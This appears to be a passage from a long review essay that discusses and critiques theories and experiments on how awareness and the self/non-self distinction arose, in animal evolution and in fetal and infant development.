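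Barron and Klein (2016), in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness*, extend the idea to insects. They argue that the vertebrate midbrain combines signals into a simulation of the moving animal in space, and that this simulation is sufficient for subjective experience. Insects have a structure called the central complex that does a similar job. The World Economic Forum's *Can insects teach us about the origins of consciousness?* (2016) describes how it combines memory, bodily needs and perception so that the insect can choose what to do. Bees use it to navigate. Conscious Entities' *Insect thoughts* (2016) notes that this central coordination contradicts an older view of the insect nervous system as decentralised. Barron and Klein exclude from their claim animals without central control and those that have it but lack the simulation.

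Their case depends on whether the midbrain is enough for awareness in vertebrates. Merker (2007) defines consciousness broadly, as covering any experienced feeling, however vague, and his best-known evidence comes from children born without a cerebral cortex. Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, think these children most plausibly feel comfort and distress. They also cite cats that had lost the whole cortex but still moved purposefully, found their way by sight and touch, and learned a visual task in a maze.

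The children's behaviour makes it plausible that they feel something. The cats are weaker evidence, since an animal might solve a maze without feeling. Even if both the children and the cats are aware, their awareness may depend little on a simulation of space, because the brainstem also regulates arousal and the body's internal state. An insect could therefore have the same simulation but lack whatever makes the children feel.

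### From a reaction to a feeling

The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey gives corollary discharge a more direct role. He thinks sensation began as a response animals made when a stimulus reached the body's surface, according to Closer to Truth's *Humphrey's Mental Representations and Brain Attractors*. Animals later began to monitor these responses through copies of the commands that produced them, which gave them a simple representation of what was happening to them. Humphrey regards this representation as a feeling. In *The Privatization of Sensation* (2000), he describes how the response stopped reaching the body's surface and the whole process eventually ran inside the brain.

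Vallortigara combines this with the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's distinction between sensation and perception. Someone who smells a rose has a sensation, the sweet smell, and also perceives that a rose is there. Vallortigara suggests that sensation and perception can occur separately, depending on whether the animal or something else moved.

Suppose a small pyramid bumps into someone's resting finger. The touch provokes a local reaction in the body, and the nervous system makes a copy of the command for that reaction. The copy accompanies the signal from the skin, and the person feels something happening to the finger. Now suppose the person reaches out and touches the pyramid. The nervous system also copies the command for the arm movement, and this copy cancels the copy of the local reaction. The signal from the skin arrives alone, so the person perceives a pyramid without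 the sensation.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that a copy of a command cancels a sensory signal, whereas Vallortigara proposes that it cancels another copy. He prefers this account because it attaches the feeling to the touch and not to the movement of the arm. He thinks the mechanism needs a circuit of at least three neurons (one sensory, one motor and one connecting them), and he expects organisms that stay fixed in one place to have no sensation.

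But reaching out to touch something does feel like something, as it did for the women who stroked each other's skin in Enmalm and colleagues' experiment. Vallortigara says he is using Block's definition of phenomenal consciousness, and by that definition perceiving a pyramid "out there" is also an experience. His mechanism might explain why a person notices the object in one case and the finger in the other, but the person is aware in both cases.

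It is also unclear why a copy should be felt when nothing cancels it. Vallortigara says that it gives the signal a sense of agency and authorship. If that sense is already felt, the account is circular, as Searle found Damasio's to be. If it is only a label, the cricket's neuron supplies something similar. *Closing the gap?* makes the related complaint that Humphrey's proposal seems open to an objection he raises against other theories, namely that the whole mechanism could operate without any feeling.

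Vallortigara himself considers harder cases, including locked-in patients, who can't move but can presumably still smell a rose. He answers that the original bodily reaction has become an internal command in the brain, so paralysis doesn't remove it. This is consistent with Humphrey's history, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers need another way to identify a reaction that no longer has to appear in the body.

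### Sensing one's own movement without marking it

Some animals respond to the effects of their own actions without any corollary discharge. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) surveys sponges, comb jellies, jellyfish and other animals for senses that respond to the animal's own actions. The survey covers the effects of changing shape, such as stretching, and of moving through water or relative to gravity.

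A sponge has no nervous system, but it pumps water through its body, and sensory hairs can signal when the flow stops. *Trichoplax*, a disc a few millimetres across with no nerves or true muscles, has cells around its edge that each contain a tiny crystal. The crystals shift when the animal tilts, and individuals that lack these cells can't climb a slope. In a comb jelly, a small weight rests on four groups of beating hairs. If the animal tips over, the weight presses harder on some groups, which changes how its swimming plates beat and turns it upright.

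The comb jelly can right itself whether it tipped itself over or a wave did. Jékely and colleagues conclude that reafference occurs throughout animal life, while corollary discharge is a later addition that allows finer control. They see reafference as a resource as well as a nuisance, since moving gives an animal information it couldn't get by staying still.

They also propose that reafference helped create a "body-self", a form of organisation that links sensing and movement so that the animal acts as a single unit. They mean it to be simpler than a conscious self, and even than Damasio's protoself, which requires a complex brain. They don't claim that a creature with a body-self is aware. Vallortigara complains that their account leaves unclear how reafference produces feeling, but the paper doesn't set out to explain that.

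The survey can't date any of these steps, because living sponges and comb jellies may differ a lot from the first animals. But it suggests a plausible order, in which animals used the sensory effects of their own movements before they could distinguish those effects from outside events. If awareness began with that distinction, it began with corollary discharge or another mechanism with the same function.

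### Are nematodes aware?

*A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes these signals as ubiquitous among animals. In nematodes and crickets, they mainly filter sensory input and block reflexes. In bats, songbirds and primates, they also help with learning and timing movements. If corollary discharge is sufficient for awareness, nematodes, which have only a few hundred neurons, are aware.

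Vallortigara is willing to accept this kind of result, holding that animals with efference copies should be phenomenally conscious, although their sensations may be too different to compare. Andrews (2025) supports the view that all existing animals are conscious, and reasons that such a widespread capacity is probably old. This makes awareness in nematodes less surprising, but it isn't evidence that corollary discharge produced it. For that, researchers would need some independent sign that nematodes feel.

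Others think awareness requires more than this. A cricket's corollary discharge works rather like a mute button, and it is hard to see why muting a signal would create a subject. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, point out that nematodes and sea slugs use a simple copy of the motor command to block a fixed reflex, which circuits outside the brain can do. An animal with long and varied sequences of actions instead needs a model of its body that it keeps updating. Barron and Klein's requirement of a spatial model would similarly include bees but exclude much simpler animals.

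Humphrey is far more restrictive, even though his theory starts from efference copies. According to *Only mammals and birds are sentient*, he thinks that visual sensations arise in the visual cortex, while the midbrain provides only unconscious perception, as in blindsight. An animal with only a midbrain might therefore perceive without feeling. This conflicts with Barron and Klein, who think the midbrain is enough. Blindsight is good evidence about human vision, but it provides little evidence about distress, which the children without a cortex seem to show.

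The nematode is also awkward for Bennett, because he puts it below the boundary of feeling even though it has a signal that marks its own movements. He could answer that evolution built the signal in, whereas a first-order self must be learned and accompany everything the animal does. Learning would then matter more than the ability to discount one's own movements.

### A test borrowed from the origin of life

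The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka base their approach on learning. They took their method from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti, who studied how life began. Scientists disagree about what life is, but Gánti found that they largely agreed on a list of capacities that together are enough for it, such as metabolism, growth and a boundary. He then looked for a single ability that a system couldn't have without all of them, so that finding it would show that life had already begun. He proposed unlimited heredity, the ability to produce an open-ended variety of descendants.

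Viruses depend on living hosts, so they couldn't have existed in a lifeless world. This is why they aren't a counterexample, even though they have unlimited heredity and arguably aren't alive.

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, apply the method to awareness. They list eight features that most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for minimal consciousness, and argue that unlimited associative learning requires all eight.

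| Feature | Why the learning requires it |
|---|---|
| Global accessibility, in which perception, memory and evaluation share information | To combine information from several senses |
| Binding, which makes a blue box look like one object | To build a compound from separate features |
| Selective attention | To pick the compound out from its background |
| Intentionality, the ability to represent the world and the body | To store the link between one thing and another |
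| Integration over time | To learn chains of events and actions |
| An evaluative system | To register outcomes as good or bad |
| Agency and embodiment | To select actions and learn what they lead to |
| A self/other distinction | To avoid confusing the effects of the animal's actions with outside events |

"Other" in the last row means the outside world, not other minds. Corollary discharge is therefore relevant to one feature out of eight.

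They call the learning "unlimited associative learning". It isn't literally unlimited, but an animal that has it could never exhaust the possible associations in its lifetime. It has five marks, which a bee visiting flowers can illustrate:

- *Compound stimuli:* the bee learns that a particular combination of colour, pattern and scent means nectar.
- *Novel stimuli:* the combination had no meaning for it beforehand, either from instinct or from experience.
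- *Second-order conditioning:* having learned about the flower, the bee can learn that a certain landmark leads to it.
- *Trace conditioning:* it can connect a scent with nectar that arrives after the scent has gone.
- *Flexible values:* if a spider moves into the flower, the bee soon stops treating it as good.

### Why new combinations need new categories

The first two marks connect this theory with categorisation. Suppose that scented blue flowers contain nectar, but blue flowers without a scent and scented flowers of other colours are bitter. If an animal gives each feature a score and adds the scores up, it has to give both blue and the scent negative scores to avoid the bitter flowers. The total for a scented blue flower is then negative too, so the animal will also avoid the nectar. It can solve the problem only by treating "blue and scented" as a category of its own.

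Evolution could build in a few such categories, but not all that an animal might need. Twenty features, each present or absent, can form more than a million combinations. An animal that can learn about any new combination has to make categories as it goes, and it also has to work out their value because it has no inherited response to them. Bronfman and colleagues argue that this requires a way to bind features, a flexible value system and a dedicated memory for compounds. They use "value" in Edelman's sense, and their design resembles his value-category memory.

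Nematodes have never passed this kind of test. They can link each feature of a compound with a reward, but no experiment has shown that they can learn about the combination. The sea slug *Aplysia* doesn't meet the novelty requirement, because it can only strengthen or weaken its responses to things that already trigger a reflex. Bronfman and colleagues can therefore accept that both animals discount their own movements but deny that either one shows the marker of awareness.

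Birch and colleagues think most vertebrates, some arthropods (such as honeybees and fruit flies), and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish probably have the full ability. This would mean awareness evolved separately at least three times, starting in the Cambrian period, just over 500 million years ago. Edelman dated its origin some 200 million years later. *A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* singles out the same three groups after comparing 35 traits in 17 animal lineages. This supports the idea that something important happened in those groups, but the traits concern the complexity of brains and cognition, not awareness.

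An animal that lacks the marker, such as a nematode, might still feel something, because Birch and colleagues treat the learning as a sign of awareness and not as a requirement for it. They also limit the claim to abilities that evolved in living things. If engineers built a machine that learned in this way without the eight features, Birch and colleagues would treat it as they treat viruses, because its ability would come from the conscious animals that designed it.

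### What would show that the learning requires awareness?

Birch and colleagues predict that, if the five marks belong together, they should tend to develop together in young animals and occur together across species. Brain damage that impairs one should also impair the others to some extent. Damage to the hippocampus is known to disrupt trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so it should also impair their learning about new compounds.

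The more important predictions connect the learning with experience. An experimenter can flash a picture and hide it with a second one, so that people report not seeing the first. If the theory is right, they may still learn something simple about the hidden picture, but they won't show unlimited associative learning. People with blindsight should fail in the same way with objects in their blind field. Whatever brain activity accompanies conscious perception should also accompany this kind of learning. Animals capable of such learning should lose the ability for stimuli masked in an equivalent way.

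Other predictions concern the drawbacks of learning so much. An animal that can recall a whole pattern from a small part of it will often be frightened when there is no danger, so active forgetting and limits on the stress response should have evolved alongside the learning.

Birch (2019), in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, had already reviewed the evidence and found it inconclusive. In one experiment, people were shown subliminal pictures, some of wallabies, followed by an electric shock. Their skin later showed a fear response to the pictures. The pictures were new and made up of many features, so they met two of the five marks. In another experiment, people apparently learned to connect spoken names with pictures of professions when both were subliminal. Neither experiment tested second-order conditioning, so the full combination of marks may still require awareness, but no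 one had directly tested this.

Nobody had tested all the components together in an animal either. Honeybees can learn about new visual compounds and can do second-order conditioning with smells, but separate experiments showed these two abilities. People can show some of the components without awareness, so finding them one by one in bees isn't enough evidence that bees are aware.

If people can learn about a combination only when they see it, this shows that the learning depends on conscious perception in humans, but a bee might manage the same learning in another way. The list of eight features is supposed to close this gap, but it rests on incomplete agreement among researchers. Some theorists hold that a state is conscious only when the creature also represents itself as being in that state, so they would deny that the eight features are sufficient. Birch and colleagues reply that these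 theorists have no convincing evidence that such self-representation is needed.

The theory's central claim has also changed. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues listed seven features and called each of them necessary. The 2020 paper claims only that the eight features are sufficient. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, revise the list, sort the learning abilities into four groups instead of five, and make the stronger claim that the processes behind the features *constitute* minimal experience. They call the brain states involved "categorizing sensory states" because the brain categorises and selects them by their past and present effects.

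They also stress that the learning marks when awareness appeared in evolution, not when it appears in an individual. Babies feel hunger before they can learn in this way, because they are born with the kind of brain that evolved for such learning. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the active brain explains awareness, and that a creature can be aware without having learned anything in this way.

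In the 2025 paper, awareness has effects of its own, unlike in Edelman's later account. Jablonka and Ginsburg argue that conscious animals changed the course of evolution through what they perceived and wanted. A female Australian peacock spider watches the male wave his legs and vibrate a brightly coloured flap, and she may eat him if the display doesn't impress her. Stick insects look like leaves because sharp-eyed predators ate the ones that didn't. These cases show that animals can judge complicated patterns, but they show that *feeling* shaped evolution only if such judgements have to be felt, which is disputed. Jablonka and Ginsburg acknowledge "some gap" between their description of behaviour and brains and phenomenal consciousness itself.

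### Could pain have come before the self?

Newen and Montemayor argue instead that the first form of awareness, which they call basic arousal, evolved as an alarm for emergencies. The body normally corrects its temperature, water and oxygen levels gradually, but a sudden threat, such as intense heat, needs an immediate response. Basic arousal includes pain and hunger, doesn't require the cortex, and probably appeared early, at least in vertebrates.

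They admit that an alarm can work unconsciously. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls back before feeling any pain. They think the pain is useful afterwards because it makes the person rest the injured hand and avoid other things that could hurt, including things that have never hurt them before.

A second form, general alertness, adds the ability to focus on one thing among many, which allows more advanced learning. Newen and Montemayor support this division with an experiment on anaesthetised macaques. Electrical stimulation of part of the thalamus woke the animals, and they lost consciousness again when it stopped. While awake, they reacted to pain and to things around them but couldn't do tasks that required focused attention. This is good evidence that an animal can be awake without being able to focus its attention. The macaques still had a cortex, so the experiment doesn't show that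 basic arousal is possible without one.

Reflexive self-consciousness, or awareness of one's own mental states, has the separate function of helping with long-term planning. Newen and Montemayor find signs of it in monkeys that could either take a memory test for a large reward or decline it for a small one. The monkeys declined more often after a long delay, as if they knew they had forgotten. Newen and Montemayor think reflexive self-consciousness is general alertness directed at oneself, not a third kind of experience.

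The self/non-self distinction plays a smaller part in this theory than in the others. An animal can draw a basic version of it by checking whether a sensory change coincides with its own motor commands and with feedback from its tendons. Newen and Montemayor think early forms of the distinction may be unconscious. If so, the fly could correct for its own turning without awareness, and an animal could feel burning heat without working out what caused it.

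Newen and Montemayor have trouble showing that the alarm has to be felt. Birch describes experiments in which rats with severed spinal cords learned to avoid shocks to their legs, although no signal from the legs could reach the brain. Some of the learning usually credited to pain can therefore happen in the spinal cord alone. Newen and Montemayor could reply that this learning is narrow, while a person who has been burned once becomes wary of anything painful. They would then be close to Ginsburg and Jablonka, since both theories would use flexible learning as the evidence for awareness. The two theories would still differ, because Newen and Montemayor think that basic arousal made the new learning possible, while Ginsburg and Jablonka think that awareness consists of the processes behind the learning.

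## What can newborns and infants tell apart, and are they aware before they can?

It is hard to test whether feeling evolved before the self, because nobody can watch the first animals become aware. The same question arises about the development of every human being, which researchers can follow with ultrasound, video and brain scans. If infants are aware before they can categorise things or separate self from non-self, those abilities can't be what first makes them aware.

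### Twins in the womb

In *Wired to Be Social*, Castiello, Becchio and colleagues (2010) studied twins to find out whether fetuses already act towards somebody else. They filmed five pairs with ultrasound for 20 minutes in the 14th week of pregnancy and again in the 18th, counted from the mother's last period (full term is about week 40). Two judges sorted the arm movements by where the hand ended up: the fetus's own mouth or eyes, the wall of the womb, or the other twin's head or back. In week 14, 31 of the 330 movements ended on the twin, compared with 96 of 328 in week 18. Over the same month, movements to the fetus's own face fell from 212 to 148.

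Movements that ended on the twin also took longest, and the hand spent more of that time slowing down. Movements to the fetus's own eyes were slower than movements to its mouth. Castiello and colleagues concluded that fetuses plan these movements and treat the twin as a special kind of target.

The slowing suggests that a fetus adjusts its arm to what it is about to touch, but this is weak evidence that it distinguishes another living thing from itself. Castiello and colleagues describe contact between growing twins as "almost inevitable", so more contact needn't mean more interest. The judges identified the target by where the hand stopped, which doesn't show where it was heading. A twin is also soft and moves, and either could slow an arm. The ultrasound took only four pictures a second, and the researchers could analyse the speed of only 58 per cent of the movements. They go too far in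 calling actions towards the twin "predominant" over self-directed ones, since even in week 18 the fetuses touched their own faces more often.

If fetuses make a self-other distinction in week 14, that is a problem for the view that the distinction is enough for awareness. Sensory signals reach the cortex through the thalamus, and the connections that carry them form only around week 24 or 25. *Evidences of emerging pain consciousness during prenatal development*, a review that found only eight relevant papers, concludes from this anatomy that awareness is unlikely before week 24. If that is right, fetuses make the distinction for more than two months without being aware.

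### A boundary inside another body

The philosopher Anna Ciaunica, who co-wrote *Why Is Anything Conscious?* with Bennett, thinks theorists should pay attention to pregnancy. Every human body develops inside another. The fetus gets oxygen, food and warmth through its mother, so the two bodies regulate themselves together before the infant has to do it alone. In her view, the first boundary between self and non-self forms within this shared system. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* similarly suggests that life in the womb may be crucial to how people first experience the self, the body and the world.

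This usefully corrects theories like Edelman's and Seth's, which identify the self with the body's regulated interior, because a fetus doesn't regulate its interior by itself. But sharing the contents of its mother's blood doesn't show that the fetus experiences itself as joined to her, or that it experiences anything. Its nervous system could also register its own movements separately while the placenta supplies its oxygen.

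A fetus gets some practice at telling its own touch from other touch. *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) explains that a fetus often brings its hand to its face in the last three months, and that it feels this touch in both places, unlike any other touch. Even a distinction that appears on the first day of life could therefore be learned. The practice continues after birth. *A Naturalistic Observation of Spontaneous Touches to the Body and Environment* (DiMercurio, Connell and colleagues, 2018) followed four infants every week from the age of three weeks, and in most sessions they touched their own bodies or the floor up to 200 times.

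### Whose touch is it?

When something touches a newborn's cheek, the infant tends to turn towards it with an open mouth, a reflex called rooting. In *Differential Rooting Response by Neonates*, Rochat and Hespos (1997) compared how infants rooted when an experimenter's finger touched their cheek and when their own hand did. Five newborns rooted more in response to the finger, while eleven four-week-olds rooted more in response to their own hand. Rochat and Hespos took both results as evidence of an inborn ability to tell one's own touch from somebody else's, and attributed the reversal to learning and to the older infants' new goals. Rochat mentions only the newborns in his 2003 paper.

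Five infants is a very small sample, and the two touches differed in more than who caused them. A fingertip feels different from a baby's fist. An infant that has just brought its hand to its face may also be trying to suck it, and so be in a different state from one lying still. These differences could change the reflex even if the infant's brain hadn't sorted the touches into "mine" and "not mine".

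A recent study of premature babies adds to the doubt. Touraton, Lejeune and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Self‐Awareness in Preterm Infants*, tested 27 of them at an average age of about 29 days. A doctor either tapped the corner of the baby's mouth with a fingertip or guided the baby's own hand there and slid it along the cheek. The babies opened their mouths or stuck out their tongues for 36 per cent of the time with their own hand and 25 per cent with the doctor's finger, although the researchers had predicted a stronger response to the doctor's finger. The full rooting response didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of touch.

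Touraton and colleagues still interpreted this as an early ability to distinguish self from non-self, and compared it with the 1997 result from four-week-olds. But if a stronger response to either touch counts as evidence of this ability, only equal responses could count against it, and a sliding hand and a tapping finger were unlikely to produce equal responses. The researchers had also planned to test 19 babies and added ten more when the result came close to the threshold for significance, which makes a false positive more likely. Even a reliable difference would not show whether newborns use corollary discharge, because the doctor moved the baby's hand and so the baby's brain had no motor command of its own from which to predict the touch.

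Filippetti, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Body Perception in Newborns*, removed the infant's own movements from the experiment. They tested 40 newborns between 12 and 103 hours old, after excluding another 20, mostly for fussiness or equipment failure. Each newborn watched a video of an older baby's cheek being stroked with a paintbrush every ten seconds, with the baby's face in view. An experimenter stroked the newborn's own cheek either at the same moment or five seconds later. Half the newborns saw the face upright and half upside down.

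| Face on the screen | Looking time when the strokes matched | Looking time when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 54.5 seconds | 39.3 seconds |
| Upside down | 40.8 seconds | 46.4 seconds (no significant difference) |

The newborns evidently noticed that what they saw matched what they felt, at least when the face was upright. Filippetti and colleagues think newborns relate an upright face to their own bodies, much as adults do with a rubber hand. A simpler explanation is that newborns take in upright faces better than inverted ones, so they were more likely to notice the timing of the brush. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether any newborn took the face to be its own.

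Later work gives some support. In a follow-up, *Newborn Body Perception*, newborns also preferred a match in where the touch landed. Older infants can tell matching from mismatching strokes on a doll's legs, and ten-month-olds lose the preference when wooden blocks replace the legs. But the direction of these preferences varies between studies. *Self or (M)other?* notes that infants watching their own movements on a screen sometimes look longer at the mismatched picture, sometimes at the matched one, and sometimes equally at both. It suggests that infants find their own live movements familiar and look for something new. This is plausible, but a preference in either direction can again count as success.

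### Do infants begin without a boundary?

Many psychologists used to believe that newborns don't distinguish themselves from the world. William James described their experience as a "blooming, buzzing confusion". The French psychologist Henri Wallon had a more specific view, which Keromnes, Chokron and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Exploring Self-Consciousness From Self- and Other-Image Recognition in the Mirror*. He thought that infants catch other people's emotions and for the first few months can't separate themselves from those people. In his view, they discover the boundary by taking turns with others, and finish discovering it at about age three.

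Rochat rejects the idea of an initial fusion, mainly because of the rooting results. *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* also cites research in which newborns responded differently to a recording of their own cry and to another newborn's. This finding and the stroking experiments make it unlikely that infants completely confuse self and other, because an infant that registered no difference would respond to both in the same way.

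Wallon's claim is harder to refute because it concerns feelings. Newborns can tell another newborn's cry from their own, but that cry can still distress them. An infant could hear the difference and still be unable to tell whose distress it is feeling. It would then distinguish its body from its surroundings to some extent, but not yet its mind from other minds.

Keromnes and colleagues also describe a view they attribute to Damasio, that primary consciousness develops between six months and a year and lets infants find their way around before they can tell themselves from the rest of the world. If this means that infants can't yet register any bodily difference between themselves and the world, the newborn studies count against it. If it means that they don't yet know they are separate individuals, the newborn studies don't contradict it, and awareness would come before that kind of self.

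### Categories at two months

Infants can't say which things belong together, so psychologists usually measure how long infants look at them. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* reports that, by this measure, infants can distinguish faces from objects at some point between four and ten months. They don't seem to separate living things from lifeless ones until about ten months.

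Brain scans give a much earlier age. O’Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, scanned 130 two-month-olds while they were awake and had usable results from 101. The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, crabs, trees, towels and shopping trolleys. The researchers compared the patterns of brain activity each picture produced. If pictures of two cats produce more similar patterns in a brain region than pictures of a cat and a tree do, that region is treating cats as alike.

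The two-month-olds already had such groupings in the lower part of the visual cortex, which adults use to recognise things. Differences in size, colour, elongation and compactness didn't explain them. The two-month-olds' brain patterns also separated living from lifeless things, but only faintly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the patterns matched this division at 0.20 in two-month-olds, 0.55 in nine-month-olds and 0.66 in adults. A rubber duck counted as living at every age. Another region, on the side of the brain, groups objects in adults but showed no sign of doing so even at nine months.

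This is good evidence that looking times underestimate infants' abilities, and it supports Barrett and Miller's claim that categorising needs no words. It is less clear what the infants are grouping, because cats and crabs might share a visual feature that the researchers didn't control for, such as texture. The results are also group averages, so they don't show that any particular infant has all the categories.

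O'Doherty and colleagues found similar groupings in an artificial neural network trained on photographs, including a version trained without labels. Few people would say that this network sees anything, so the patterns in an infant's brain can't show by themselves that the infant is aware of a cat.

We also don't know whether these categories exist at birth. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether the infants learned them in eight weeks of seeing or whether their brains were already prepared to make them. So even if newborns are aware, that wouldn't yet refute the claim that awareness requires categorising, especially since newborns may also have categories for sounds, smells and touch.

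### From a body to a "me"

Rochat divides the development of the self into five levels, plus a starting level at which there is no self-awareness. He illustrates them by describing how a person at each level interprets a mirror.

| Level | Approximate age | What the child can do | Rochat's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Confusion | None | Takes the reflection for more of the room, or for somebody else | Birds fly into mirrors, and adults sometimes startle at their own reflection |
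| 1. Differentiation | Birth | Registers that its own body differs from other things | Rooting |
| 2. Situation | 2 months | Registers where its body is in relation to other things | Infants suck a dummy differently when its sounds rise and fall with the pressure of their sucking. Newborns don't |
| 3. Identification | 18 months | Recognises the reflection as "me" | The child reaches for a sticker on its own forehead |
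| 4. Permanence | 3 years | Recognises itself in the past | The child connects itself with an earlier video |
| 5. Self-consciousness | 4 to 5 years | Considers how it appears to others | The child understands that other people can have false beliefs |

Some of the best evidence for the second level comes from infants aged four to six months. When they can barely sit up, they are less inclined to reach for a toy if reaching might topple them. They also reach less when an experimenter puts weights on their wrists, although they can still move their arms easily. They seem to take account of what their bodies can do.

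Rochat calls the first two levels "implicit", because infants show them only in what they perceive and do. The evidence for both is that infants respond differently to different conditions. Kahl and Kopp's handwriting program also responds differently to its own movements, so "self-awareness" doesn't have to mean that the infant feels like a self.

The third level depends on the mirror mark test, which chimpanzees also pass. In the classic 1978 version for children, a mother pretended to wipe her child's face and left a spot of rouge on the nose. The children were 9 to 24 months old, and most began to pass between 15 and 24 months, according to LibreTexts' *Development of Sense of Self*.

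Self-recognition is still incomplete at age three. Three-year-olds reach for a sticker on their heads when they see it in a live video, but not when they see it in a recording made three minutes earlier. One three-year-old named herself in the video, noticed the sticker and asked, "but why is she wearing my shirt?"

Failing the mark test is poor evidence that a child has no concept of itself. A child may recognise itself but not care about the mark, or may think it impolite to touch it. When the psychologist Tanya Broesch and others gave a simplified version to 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to six years, hardly any of them touched the mark, though the six-year-olds surely knew who they were.

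Experience with mirrors also matters. Rochat cites the anthropologist Edmund Carpenter's account of Biami adults in Papua New Guinea who had apparently never seen a clear reflection. When Carpenter showed them mirrors and photographs of themselves, they covered their mouths, ducked and then stood staring. Rochat thinks they were shocked to discover how they looked to other people. Whatever the explanation, they obviously had a sense of self before Carpenter arrived.

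### When does awareness begin?

In the 1980s, surgeons still quite often operated on infants without an anaesthetic. Infants cry and pull away when something injures them, but these reactions needn't involve pain. In *Markers of consciousness in infants*, Frohlich and Bayne (2024) know of no well-confirmed way to tell whether a newborn's reactions involve pain, so they look for awareness in other ways.

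Researchers learn which brain responses accompany awareness by asking adults what they experienced, but nobody can check whether the same responses accompany awareness in infants. Frohlich and Bayne therefore propose using several different signs. If signs that are reliable in adults all appear at roughly the same age, awareness is a good explanation, even though any one sign might be misleading.

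*Consciousness in the cradle* (Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two camps. "Late-onset" theorists think awareness needs mental abilities that infants are unlikely to have before their first birthday. "Early-onset" theorists date it to around birth, or even to the last three months of pregnancy. The paper favours an early date, based on four kinds of evidence.

| Sign | What researchers look for | Earliest good evidence |
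|---|---|---|
| Brain networks | A link between the default mode network, which is active in daydreaming and thinking about oneself, and a network for attention | Birth |
| Attention | Noticing one picture makes the infant miss the next | 5 months |
| Combining the senses | Seeing a speaker's lips changes the sound that the infant hears | 5 months, less consistently at 4 |
| Broken patterns | A slow brain response when a sequence of sounds breaks a rule | Newborns |

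The attention test uses the attentional blink. A picture that holds an adult's attention can stop them from seeing another picture shown 200 milliseconds later. In five-month-olds, the gap can be as long as 1,200 milliseconds. This suggests that infants take much longer than adults to become aware of something, if they are aware of it at all.

The lip-reading test pairs the sound "ba" with a video of someone saying "ga", which makes people hear "da". In adults, the effect disappears when researchers keep the video out of awareness, so it is a better sign of awareness than most other forms of combining the senses, some of which can happen unconsciously.

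The evidence from newborns comes mainly from measuring how the brain responds when a pattern is broken. Suppose a baby repeatedly hears three high notes followed by a low one. The brain can respond to the low note without awareness, because it differs from the notes just before it. But after many repetitions the baby can come to expect the whole sequence, so four high notes in a row would break the pattern. In adults, a slow brain response to a break in the sequence generally occurs only when the person is conscious. Experiments have found a similar response in three-month-olds, newborns, and fetuses from week 35 of pregnancy.

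The fetal result is doubtful, because the fetuses didn't respond to the odd note within a sequence. The neuroscientist Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz has questioned whether they were following the pattern. They may have heard each sequence as a single sound, in which case a different sequence was just a new sound.

Frohlich and Bayne conclude that awareness is likely by five months, if not earlier. They think newborns may have at least brief periods of it, but researchers have not yet found any of the behavioural signs at birth. Measurements of the complexity of brain activity don't settle the matter either. Around the time of birth, spontaneous activity gets more complex, as it should if awareness is emerging, but the brain's response to sounds gets less complex.

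These signs can date awareness roughly, but they are poor evidence of what produces it. To be surprised by four high notes, a brain has to treat each sequence as another case of the same thing and predict the next one. Hearing "da" means putting a sound into a speech category. Researchers have chosen signs that already involve categorising and predicting, so it would be circular to use the fact that the signs appear when infants have those abilities as evidence that awareness depends on them.

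*When does consciousness arise?* (Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull, 2026) argues that this research focuses too much on the cortex. The paper traces awareness to the upper brainstem, where one set of cells keeps the brain awake and a region called the periaqueductal grey makes being awake feel good or bad. Extensive damage to this region removes nearly all signs of consciousness in several mammals. Since the brainstem matures long before the cortex, the paper suggests that a fetus may have simple feelings in the last three months of pregnancy.

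They have a good answer to the objection that a fetus's nerve fibres lack the fatty coating that speeds up signals in adults, because the systems they have in mind use slow, mostly uncoated fibres anyway. But the damage studies show only that the brainstem is needed for awareness in animals that also have a working cortex, not that a mature brainstem is enough. If it is, awareness begins with the state of the body, and Edelman was wrong to require a comparison between the body and a categorised world.

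Most specialists think consciousness begins early. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) collected replies from 247 people at two conferences. Three-quarters thought newborns are conscious, and only 9 per cent thought they aren't. The most popular starting point was after week 24 of pregnancy, chosen by 44 per cent, but 49 per cent thought *self*-consciousness begins after six months of age. The survey defined consciousness as subjective experience but didn't define self-consciousness, so some people may have been thinking of recognising oneself in a mirror and others of something simpler.

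The survey shows what experts find plausible, which isn't the same as evidence. Passos-Ferreira has argued separately that brain imaging and behaviour together favour awareness in newborns. The experts surveyed also preferred such evidence to theories of consciousness as a guide to whether infants are aware, by about 60 per cent to 30. This is sensible when the theories themselves are in question, because someone who assumes that awareness requires a concept of oneself will conclude that newborns aren't aware, whatever their brains and behaviour are like.

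### Can anyone tell which comes first?

Theories that make awareness depend on a *concept* of oneself are hard to defend, because infants are probably aware by five months and most don't recognise themselves in a mirror for at least another ten. The mirror mark test may miss some children who have the concept, but nobody has good evidence of it in a five-month-old. Claiming that infants feel nothing until their second year would mean dismissing every sign of awareness that researchers accept in adults. A more reasonable view is that the concept changes awareness, for instance by making embarrassment possible.

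If newborns can already tell their own bodies from other people's, that ability probably began to develop in the womb, and perhaps awareness did too. A newborn that roots towards a stranger's finger might be aware because it makes this distinction. It might equally have been aware first, or have gained both when the same nerve connections matured, and its behaviour would be the same in each case.

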